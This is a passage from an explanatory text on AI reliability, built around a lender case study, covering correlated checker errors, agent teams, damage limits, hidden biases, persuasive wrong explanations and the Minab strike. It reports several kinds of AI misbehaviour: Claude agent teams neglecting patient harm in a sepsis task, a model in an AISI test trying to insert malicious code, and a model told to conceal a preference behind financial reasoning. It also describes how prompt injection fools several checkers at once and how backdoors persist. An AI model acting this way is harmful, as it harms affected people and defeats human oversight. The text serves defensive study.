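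A panel of models can also outvote members that have the correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### Whether different models help

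Using two copies of the same model is a particularly weak check. In an experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), two copies of one Mistral model both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one of them failed. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced this overlap, but choosing that model from another company did not reduce it significantly further.

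Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why variety may not help much. If two checkers accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each of the lender's two checkers accepts 10% of forged payslips. If their mistakes were independent, 1% of forgeries would get past both. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% would get past both, and at 0.26, 3.3% would. Gorbett and colleagues measured these average correlations for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, respectively, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. In their data, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families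 both accepted 8.9%. The order was reversed with a second type of classifier. Choosing a more accurate checker may therefore be better than choosing one that differs more from the first.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, however, that when both models in a pair are wrong, two accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answer than two less accurate ones.

A checker helps most when it has evidence of its own. Pan and colleagues warn that a stage which adds no new information only reprocesses what earlier stages had, and may lose details. If three models check the same forged payslip, they all rely on the same false evidence, and a lender would learn more by phoning the employer.

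### When everyone assumes someone else will check

Extra agents may add little safety if they make the same mistakes, or if each leaves the checking to the others. Psychologists call the second problem *diffusion of responsibility*, and first studied it in bystanders at emergencies. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in teams of Claude models.

In one experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which raised the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose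 which one to miss.

In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a project manager divided it among eight coders that ran on the same model and couldn't message one another. Each arrangement ran about 30 times per model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 and 5 points for the two less capable models.

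To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients, or tried to fix it. Mythos Preview did all three less often in teams. Coders tended to stay within their own module even when they saw a problem that a single agent would have fixed. Across all five models, the single agent's catch rate was 24 percentage points higher than the team's. After the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to 4 points, so those behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of it.

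Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two models. The best arrangement combined a document stating the safety requirements with a *safety lead*, one coder who was responsible for the whole program and was allowed to change any part of it. In this experiment, that combination brought teams back to about the level of a single agent with every model.

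The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is weaker in a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. Teams again did worse, but testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, so a model's result on one task is a poor guide to its result on another. The model that labeled the sepsis transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

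If the lender uses separate agents to read statements, estimate risk and write letters, it should give one of them, or preferably a person, the job of testing the whole process and the authority to stop it.

### Limiting the damage

Some failures will get past every test and checker, so engineers also limit what a failure can do. The lender has several ways to do this:

- *Fallback* means switching to something simpler when the main system misbehaves. If the neural network's estimates suddenly shift, the lender can use the two-weight formula until someone finds out why. It will make more mistakes on ordinary applications, but staff can check every one by hand.
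- *Rollback* means restoring an earlier state. The lender keeps the previous version of each model and can return to it within minutes. Nobody can roll back a letter that has reached an applicant, so the lender might hold letters for a few hours before sending them.
- *Least privilege* means giving each component only the access it needs. The agent that requests missing payslips doesn't need every customer's credit file.
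- *Escalation* means passing a case to a person. If the lender escalates 4,000 borderline applications a year and each takes 15 minutes, it needs 1,000 hours of a loan officer's time.

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cybersecurity agencies from five countries tell organisations to anticipate what could go wrong with an agent and to monitor it continuously. The Directorate also advises introducing agents gradually and only for low-risk tasks. According to Information Security Buzz, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants companies to prioritise reversibility over efficiency until standards and security tools improve. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the Centre considers an agent unready for use if its operators cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does.

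A real incident provides some evidence that such measures work. In July 2026, a model being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards, so the test didn't reflect ordinary use. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* reports that the institute concluded human review and good security practice were critical in limiting the damage.

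### When someone causes the failure on purpose

The rule of three, the rate per mile and the majority-vote formula all assume that future conditions will resemble those the data came from. A recession can make that assumption false, and an attacker deliberately tries to. After 300,000 trials without a serious fault, the lender could be confident that fewer than one ordinary application in 100,000 triggers one. But that limit, like the estimate for the currency fault, doesn't apply to a fraud ring that knows what triggers the fault.

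Redundancy is also weaker against attacks, because an attacker can design one input to make every copy fail. Text that fooled the most resistant model in the prompt-injection competition often fooled the others too, so three checkers that read the same hidden instruction may all follow it. Error-correcting memory was similarly vulnerable to an attacker who could flip several bits in one block.

A falling failure rate is also harder to interpret when the failures come from attacks. A drop in accidents after a repair probably means that the repair worked, but a drop in attacks may mean that the attackers are waiting or have found a method that the lender doesn't detect. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no finite test can rule out an attacker who does nothing until the system has passed, and finds that continued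 monitoring limits the harm if approval can be withdrawn.

Failure-mode analysis remains useful against attackers, provided the table of failures includes what attackers want. For each failure, the lender can ask who would profit from it and which inputs that person controls. It should rank those failures by how much an attacker could gain, since past frequency is a poor guide to deliberate attacks.

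Limits on damage are the most reliable protection because they don't depend on how often failures occur. Suppose the lender allows only ten automatic approvals of foreign-currency loans a week. If each loan is 20,000 dollars, the fraud ring can take at most 200,000 dollars a week, whether it sends 300 applications or 3,000, and the backlog may alert a loan officer. A separate program has to enforce the limit, since an agent that obeys a hidden instruction may ignore a rule that exists only in its own instructions.

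However, attackers can exploit some of these safeguards. They could deliberately trigger the fallback, because the two-weight formula is easy to work out and then satisfy with false figures. They could also send hundreds of borderline applications to exhaust the loan officers. Rollback fails if the tampering is older than the backups. If the contractor's false records were already in the training data when the lender saved its oldest version, every version it can restore has the same backdoor.

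## How opaque decisions hide bias

Spending limits, fallbacks and human reviewers help against failures that somebody recognises. When the lender's model declines the nurse with the spotless record, nothing looks wrong. The score is in the usual range, the letter reaches the right person, and many other applicants are declined for good reasons. Each refusal would look just as ordinary if the model declined nurses from one part of town much more often than equally reliable borrowers elsewhere.

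*Bias* here means a systematic shift in decisions caused by an attribute, such as an applicant's sex, religion or postcode. A bias isn't necessarily unfair, since an applicant's debts also shift a lender's decisions, and they should. But people can judge whether a bias is unfair only if they know it exists.

### Three sources of opacity

A system is *opaque* when the people who build it, use it or are affected by it cannot tell why it decides as it does. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) traces opacity to secrecy, a lack of technical expertise, and the nature and scale of learned models.

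Even a simple model can be opaque if its owner keeps it secret. The lender might refuse to publish its two-weight formula so that competitors can't copy it and applicants can't game it. Outsiders could understand the formula if they saw it, so a court could solve the problem by ordering the lender to disclose it.

Disclosure is less useful to people who lack expertise. If the lender put its code and its few hundred thousand weights online, the nurse could download everything and still learn nothing without an expert's help.

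If the lender uses a large learned model, even its own developers can't identify which part of the model led to the nurse's rejection. A company may also find this form of opacity convenient, because saying that nobody can explain the model sounds more respectable than admitting it would rather not look.

### How a postcode can replace a deleted attribute

Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data is an obvious way to prevent bias. Suppose the lender's archive holds 1,000 borrowers with the same income, debts and years in the job. Half belong to ethnic group A and half to group B, and 8% of each group failed to repay. But the lender's former staff recorded some B borrowers as defaulters when they had only paid late, so the archive shows a default rate of 8% for A and 16% for B.

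A model trained on this archive with the group as an input would approve everyone in A and nobody in B, because the cutoff is 10%. The lender notices this and retrains the model without the group, but keeps the postcode as an input.

| Postcode | Group A | Group B | Recorded default rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 100 | (400 × 8% + 100 × 16%) ÷ 500 = 9.6% | Approve |
| South | 100 | 400 | (100 × 8% + 400 × 16%) ÷ 500 = 14.4% | Decline |

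If new applicants follow the same residential pattern, the retrained model approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, even though it has no information about anyone's group and the two groups repay equally well. It also declines the members of group A who live in the south.

The postcode is a *proxy*, a seemingly neutral input that correlates with a protected attribute. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) uses the same example, a postal code that correlates with nationality or ethnicity.

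An accuracy test wouldn't expose the problem, because the test records contain the same false defaults. Deleting the postcode might not fix it, since a neural network can combine several weak proxies into a strong one. And if the lender no longer records which group applicants belong to, it can't find out that it approves 80% of one group and 20% of the other.

### A benefits model in the Netherlands

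From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits office used a learned model to choose which applications for rent and childcare benefits its staff should check by hand. The Dutch finance ministry explained the model to parliament in a letter dated 26 November 2021, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*. The model learned from thousands of applications that staff had already judged correct or incorrect. Every month it gave each pending application a risk score between 0 and 1, and staff checked those with the highest scores. New applicants received no money until the check was over, which sometimes took months.

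One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. The office included it partly because of a fraud case involving Bulgarians and partly because staff had found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister 2.75 million euros for three unlawful ways of handling nationality data, including this one, which it judged discriminatory (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

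The office removed nationality from the childcare model in October 2018, but applicants without Dutch nationality were still overrepresented among the highest scores. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, about 21% of the applicants with the 1,000 highest childcare scores in one month of 2019 lacked Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5% of the rest. The share was also 21% among the people whom staff checked between 2015 and 2019, mostly before the removal.

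One of the remaining inputs was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which was meant to show how long someone had been in the Netherlands, according to the office's own documentation. The median number was 2 years old among people selected for childcare checks and 28 years old among all recipients. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), an official follow-up, states that this input had a discriminatory effect too. The model had no input for where people lived, yet 31% of the top 1,000 lived in the country's four largest cities, compared with 12.5% of the rest.

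The citizen number can't explain the whole pattern. Of the top 1,000, 82% had a family income below 20,000 euros and 87% were single, compared with 7% and 14% of the rest. The ministry points out that people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk having to repay the most. In a second letter, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), dated 8 December, it told parliament that it couldn't isolate any single input's effect on the score, because the inputs strengthened or weakened one another and removing one changed the rest. This also casts doubt on the ministry's reason for dropping nationality. It said nationality no longer helped to predict mistakes, but other inputs may have carried the same information.

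All of Burrell's sources of opacity were present. The benefits office had hardly any experience with such models when it built this one, and the staff who checked applications did not know an application's score or why it had been selected. In another *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), dated 7 December, the ministry acknowledged that the office had wrongly told the regulator in 2017 that it held no data on second nationalities. The office corrected the statement only in 2019.

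Yet the bias was visible from a simple comparison of the people selected with everyone else, without knowing how the model worked internally. According to the ministry, nobody properly reviewed the output as a whole until an advisory committee asked about it in late 2019.

The model may also have learned from the office's harsh decisions. Until October 2019, staff applied the rules so strictly that a missing document could cost a family its whole childcare benefit, and their conclusions became new training examples for the model. Some of the applications labeled "incorrect" may therefore have resembled the lender's false defaults.

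Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the nearly 93,000 applications that the model selected. The follow-up found no sign that they treated applicants the model selected more harshly than people selected in other ways, although its comparison group for rent benefits was unsuitable. It did not examine whether the model should have selected these applicants. The model was only part of the childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the Dutch government in 2021 (Dutch News, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024). Some of the fraud investigations that harmed parents didn't use the model.

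The regulator warned in 2024 that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms. In August 2025 it asked the tax administration for a plan to test its selection tools, according to Belastingdienst's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025).

### Biases that a model's reasoning leaves out

The Dutch model produced a score without reasons. A language model writes out a chain of thought, but this may not mention every bias. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for *unverbalised biases*, which are factors that systematically shift a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons.

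In the study, seven language models from 2025 decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students to university. They assessed 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3.

The researchers asked another language model to suggest possible biases rather than choosing them in advance. For each task, they showed it 30 sample applications and asked what might influence a biased person. For each suggestion, another model rewrote the applications in two versions that were meant to differ only in that attribute. One version of a loan application might call the applicant "he" and the other "she", with the same income and debts. Another model checked these pairs and threw out 42% of the suggested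 attributes, mostly because the rewriting had also changed something else.

The model under test then judged both versions. When its two decisions differed, yet another model checked whether the reasoning cited the attribute as a justification. The researchers counted an attribute as unmentioned if the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of these cases. Merely repeating a detail from the application didn't count as citing it, but calling the detail irrelevant did.

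### Counting the flips

The researchers used *McNemar's test* to decide whether an attribute really mattered. Suppose, for illustration, that a model judges 2,500 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's religion. In 224 pairs it approves only the minority-religion version, in 131 it approves only the majority-religion version, and in the other 2,145 it decides both versions the same way. The difference in approval rates is

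(224 − 131) ÷ 2,500 ≈ 3.7 percentage points

If religion made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In 355 tosses the expected number of heads is 177.5, and the standard deviation is √355 ÷ 2 ≈ 9.4. The 224 flips are therefore about 4.9 standard deviations above what chance predicts. McNemar's test uses the square of this number, which simplifies to

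(224 − 131)² ÷ (224 + 131) ≈ 24

Chance alone would produce a value this large less than once in a million tests.

A single pair of applications with different decisions proves little about bias, as the 131 flips in the other direction show. The models' answers vary between runs, so some decisions would flip even if the two applications were identical. Such flips go both ways about equally often, so only the surplus in one direction is evidence of bias.

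Testing many attributes can also produce false discoveries. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of every 100 attributes with no effect would appear to have one. The researchers therefore divided 5% by the number of attributes, a method called the *Bonferroni correction*. With 100 attributes, each has to meet a threshold of 0.05%, which requires a McNemar value of about 12 instead of 3.8.

The researchers also tested in stages, beginning with about 200 pairs and doubling the number each time. Repeated checks make a false result from chance more likely, so they required much stronger evidence in the early stages than in the later ones. They dropped any attribute that had less than a 1% chance of ever reaching the threshold. Stopping early saved about a third of the cost.

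The study found 52 unverbalised biases, but only 35 have a 95% range that excludes zero, even though all 52 passed strict tests. The ranges exaggerate the uncertainty because the researchers calculated them with a method designed for two unrelated groups, which ignores the pairing. For the 224 and 131 flips above, a paired calculation gives a range of roughly 2 to 5 points.

### What shifted the decisions

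The table shows some of the results for loans.

| Model | Version with more approvals | Difference in approvals | Flipped decisions that cited the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 points | 1.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Formal language | 4.4 points | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 points | 12.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flawless English | 3.5 points | 1.0% |

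A single sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation was enough to produce the religion result. In one pair of applications with identical figures, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. In another pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model wrote that the income was implausible for a janitor and might indicate fraud. When it described him as African American, the model called the income strong and approved the loan. Either argument would look reasonable to a loan officer who saw only one of them.

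All 22 gender effects favoured women, and all 21 race or ethnicity effects favoured the minority group. The researchers often tested one attribute in several ways, for instance by changing first names in one test and pronouns in another, so these results amount to fewer than 43 separate findings. Earlier research on human employers found a large bias in the opposite direction. Applicants with typically White names got far more callbacks. A lender that checked its model only for the traditional prejudices would have missed these effects.

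Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" neutrally and leave it to others to judge whether an effect is unfair. Some factors could be legitimate. A lender might argue that a carefully written application is a sign of a careful borrower, but it would have trouble defending a preference for one religion.

The method can miss biases. It tests only the attributes that a language model suggests, and its strict thresholds exclude many small effects. In five repeat runs on Gemma 3 12B, it found the gender bias every time but an ethnicity bias only twice. It also can't recognise reasoning that cites a proxy, such as a hobby associated with one group. The tasks were all yes-or-no decisions, and the hiring test covered only software engineering jobs. Rewriting an application may also change more than the intended attribute, which could create an effect or reverse its apparent direction. The researchers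 think this is unlikely to explain results that recur across thousands of applications and several companies' models.

Grok 4.1 Fast had few unverbalised biases, but it could still be biased. It mentioned race and gender far more often than the other models, and on loan applications it often added that they were irrelevant. The method counts such a disclaimer as a mention, so it would drop the attribute even if the attribute had in fact affected the decision.

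A paired test can also miss bias that works through a proxy. In the postcode example, the lender could switch the recorded group on every application without changing any decision, because the model never sees the group. To find that bias, the lender would have to compare approval rates between groups, as the Dutch ministry eventually did.

### When hidden bias is a security problem

A bias can do harm without anyone exploiting it, but it becomes a security weakness if outsiders can discover which attribute improves their result and fake it. The Dutch rent model treated a rent divisible by ten as a sign of a mistake, presumably because real rents are usually exact to the cent. Of the applications selected, 42% had such a rent, compared with 6% of all applications. A fraudster who knew this could have claimed a rent of 651.37 euros instead of 650, and would probably have received a lower risk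 score.

The language models' preferences would be even easier to exploit, since any chatbot can turn casual or faulty English into formal prose. Suppose the fraud ring sends 300 applications for 20,000 dollars each to a lender that uses Gemma 3 27B to make the decisions. If formal language had the same effect as in the study, the ring would get about 13 extra loans, worth roughly 260,000 dollars. It could do better by choosing borderline applications, because the average effect includes many applications that would be rejected however they were worded.

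This is harder to block than an instruction hidden in a bank statement. Honest applicants also write formal English, so a filter can't use it to detect manipulation, and the model's reasoning will usually mention only the applicant's finances.

Deliberate bias can also look accidental. To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to follow a preference, never mention it, and justify every decision on ordinary financial grounds. The method detected 34 of 40 such preferences. It missed the other six because it wrongly counted related words in the financial reasoning as an admission of the preference. The preferences were crude, since the model was told to always approve one kind of applicant and always reject the other. A saboteur who shifted decisions by only two or three points would be harder to catch.

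Even when a test finds a bias, it can't show whether anyone intended it. Training data could produce 224 flips one way and 131 the other because a contractor tampered with it or because it came from old records that reflect past prejudice, so a contractor who tampered with the data could blame the records. Evidence of intent has to come from documents showing who chose the inputs, wrote the instructions and supplied the data. The Dutch ministry released more than seventy documents about its model but could not guarantee that the set was complete, because staff had never archived most of them centrally.

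## How opacity leads people to trust AI too little or too much

The lender's loan officers can overrule the model, so its biases and other mistakes do less harm if the officers know when to doubt it. Trust is *well placed* when people rely on a system more in cases where it is more likely to be right. *Over-reliance* means accepting bad advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting good advice.

How much someone trusts a system on average is a poor guide to whether they trust it too little or too much. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and two officers each overrule 50. The first overrules exactly the wrong ones. The second picks 50 at random, typically overruling 47 or 48 good recommendations and two or three bad ones. Both officers accept the model's advice 95% of the time, but only the first improves on it.

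Opacity makes it hard to do what the first officer did. Suppose an applicant owes a full year's income but has held the same job for 35 years. The two-weight formula gives a default probability of about 8%, so the model recommends approval. An officer who sees only the debts and the 8% may assume the model is wrong and decline the loan. The same officer may accept an 8% estimate that is far too low for an applicant in the town where the factory closed, because nothing on the screen shows that the model does not account for the closure.

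### What misplaced trust costs

Suppose 5% of the model's recommendations are wrong, acting on a wrong one costs 50, and a perfect check costs 1. Per application, accepting every recommendation costs 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 on average, and checking every recommendation costs 1.

A signal that picks out the doubtful cases allows the officer to do better. Say the model reports low confidence on 20% of applications, and is wrong about 21% of those but only 1% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 5%. If the officer checks only the low-confidence applications, the average cost is

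0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.6

| What the officer checks | Cost of checks | Cost of missed mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Everything | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| A random 20% | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| The 20% with low confidence | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Only the other 80% | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

Checking is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. Without a signal, the model has a 5% chance of being wrong on each application, so the officer should check them all. The last row shows that an officer who doubts the model mostly where it is right incurs a higher cost than one who never checks.

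Confidence is useful here only if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. For some agents the Princeton team tested, it was barely lower. Distrusting the model completely is also unsafe. An officer who ignored it and was wrong 15% of the time would cost the lender 7.5 per application.

Real checks also miss some mistakes. If the officer catches only a share c of them, checking everything costs 1 + (1 − c) × 2.5, which is less than the cost of accepting everything only if c is above 40%. An officer who approves a loan because the model's reasons seem convincing has spent time on a check that may catch very little.

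### Uneasy about AI, but using it anyway

Companies often use AI systems that nobody can explain to them. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers had already built AI into their core business. Thirteen named explainability as a key challenge, and two said transparency can increase trust in decisions. Yet ten, including eight of the thirteen concerned about explainability, said they had to have "blind faith" that outside suppliers were complying with the rules.

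The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, and interviews are better evidence of what people worry about than of how they treat a particular output. Still, general unease of this kind does little to help a loan officer, who needs reasons to doubt specific recommendations, because it lowers trust in good and bad ones alike.

### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

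Explanations should provide such reasons. If the model cites an applicant's steady salary, an officer who knows that the employer has closed can see the mistake. But a language model can also write a fluent argument for a wrong answer, and an attacker may be able to make that argument more convincing.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, call this an *adversarial explanation attack*. The attacker changes only the explanation people read, not the system's wrong answer. Possible routes include hidden instructions, poisoned fine-tuning data, and the software that carries text from the model to the user's screen. At the lender, a fraud ring might control a plug-in that displays the model's reasons. Suppose the model wrongly approves 30 of the ring's applications and officers normally catch 12 of them. If better-sounding reasons led officers to catch only 6, the ring would get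 6 more loans, worth $120,000.

The study had 205 participants from a US university and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice questions in random order, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating, such as the explanation itself or their own knowledge.

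The researchers instructed a language model to write the explanations so that they would persuade the reader that the given answer was correct. They varied the form of reasoning, the type of evidence, the tone and the layout, which gave 126 combinations. Other models checked that each explanation followed its assigned style and rated how trustworthy it seemed. The researchers then removed the lowest-rated explanations.

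One sample question asked what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing. The epiglottis, a flap above the airway, folds down, but the AI answered that it moves upward. The AI's explanation compared the flap to a smart lid and cited a well-known physiology textbook.

### How well people told right from wrong

Across all questions, trust averaged about 4.75 for right answers and only slightly less, 4.38, for wrong ones. Even the wrong answers scored above 4, the middle of the scale. Although three quarters of the answers were wrong, average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 during the survey.

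Fan and colleagues emphasise a smaller difference, 4.59 against 4.53, which was not statistically significant. That comparison covers only the roughly 65% of ratings that participants based on the explanation. It probably makes people look easier to fool than they were, because it excludes ratings from participants who recognised a wrong answer and gave their own knowledge as the reason. When participants relied on their own knowledge, right answers scored 5.76 and wrong ones 4.47.

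The results varied widely with the difficulty and subject of the question.

| Questions | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Hard | about 4.5 | 4.73 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 |

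Participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones on hard questions and on questions about health and business. A loan officer who used their trust in an answer to decide whether to check it would be in the last row of the cost table. People are also most likely to want advice on these questions, since they seldom need help with ones they can answer themselves.

The most persuasive explanations resembled an expert's, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. Wrong answers explained in the most effective style scored 0.91 points higher than right answers. Flattering or sympathetic explanations generally did worse than neutral ones. However, the 126 combinations averaged only about 50 wrong-answer ratings each, so some of them may have ranked near the top by chance.

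Participants without a bachelor's degree trusted wrong answers only 0.19 points less than right ones. The gap was 0.56 points for those with a bachelor's degree and 0.59 for those with a master's. By age, it was 0.14 among 18- to 24-year-olds and 1.07 among people aged 65 or older, but the oldest group had only five participants.

Fan and colleagues also count people who already trusted AI strongly among the most vulnerable, because this group gave wrong answers a relatively high score of 4.61. But the same group gave right answers 5.78, the largest gap of any group sorted by initial trust. By the definition of well-placed trust, these participants were therefore the best at telling when AI was right.

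Participants may not have learned from experience to trust the AI less, even though their average trust in the next answer fell from 4.1 after one detected attack to about 2 after ten in a row. The study counted any rating from 1 to 3 as a detection, so the longest streaks may simply come from participants who gave nearly everything a low rating.

### What the experiment leaves open

No participant saw a wrong answer without an explanation, so the study can't show how much trust the explanations added. Participants were also asked how much they trusted the explanation, and someone might admire an argument without being willing to act on it. Fan and colleagues describe their estimates as a lower bound for more complex settings, where people may be short of time. They may be right, but the study didn't include professionals at work, such as loan officers, who have the applicant's file, some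 training and a reason to care about the outcome.

Fan and colleagues suggest that software should look up every number and citation in an explanation and mark any it can't confirm. They haven't tested this, and a simple version would have approved the swallowing explanation because the textbook it cites exists. The software would also have to check whether the book supports the claim.

Explanations can help people catch mistakes under some conditions. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work in which people spotted models' errors by reading a debate between two language models, even on topics beyond their expertise. A debate also gives the reader the case against the answer. The lender could do the same by showing officers the strongest reason to decline next to the model's reasons to approve, or it could ask them to write down their own judgement before they see the model's.

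### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) puts the number of children at 123. The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, with help from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled intelligence and command platform. According to press reports, over-reliance on AI contributed to the school strike, but the Pentagon has not published its findings, and AI's role remains in dispute.

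The evidence that the intelligence was out of date is stronger. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes satellite images that show new separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a US media report on the Pentagon's internal investigation. According to that report, the military had identified the site as a military facility years earlier, and US analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

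Accounts of the software's role differ. According to the report that 凤凰网 relays, investigators listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

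If the first account is right, staff relied on a check that the software never made, and telling them clearly what Maven does and doesn't check might have helped. If the second is right, they disregarded a warning, so a more transparent system might have made little difference. Both accounts could be true, but of different staff or programs.

The role of Anthropic's Claude is also unclear. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Investigators had examined whether any AI model was to blame.

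EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports the retired US general's view and cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Even if Petraeus is right, the person who decided may have had no good way to judge the recommendation. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendations, which is difficult when they have little time and don't know the reasons for them.

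Militaries made such mistakes before they had AI. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies existing procedures can speed up that kind of error. Lewis thinks it matters less whether a human or a machine decides than whether anyone checks the answer afterwards.

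Nobody outside the government can yet check how staff used Maven on the day of the Minab school strike. An unnamed official told Michigan Public (2026) that the US opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment found it at fault. In early July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings. The Pentagon had also delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, so most of what the public knows about this comes from anonymous officials.

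## How explanation methods work and how they can mislead

Reasons can help a loan officer decide which recommendations to doubt, but only if the reasons are true. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what caused the output. The lender has four main ways to explain a decision, and unfaithful explanations are much easier to catch with some than with others.

| Explanation | What goes in | What comes out | What someone can check |
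|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | The model's complete rule | The same rule, applied to one applicant | Whether the rule gives that decision, by working it out by hand |
| Feature attribution | One application, a baseline to compare it with, and many queries to the model | A number for each input | Whether the numbers add up, and which baseline the program used |
| Counterfactual | One application and access to the model | A changed application that would get a different decision | Whether it really does, by running it |
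| A language model's own account | The application and a request for reasons | Text | Very little from the text alone |

### Models that people can read

In the two-weight formula, the applicant who owed half a year's income and had held a job for five years got z = −1.5. The formula starts at −3, adds 2 for the debts, and subtracts 0.5 for the years in the job. Nothing else can have influenced the decision, because the formula has no other inputs. The explanation is the model itself, so it can't be unfaithful.

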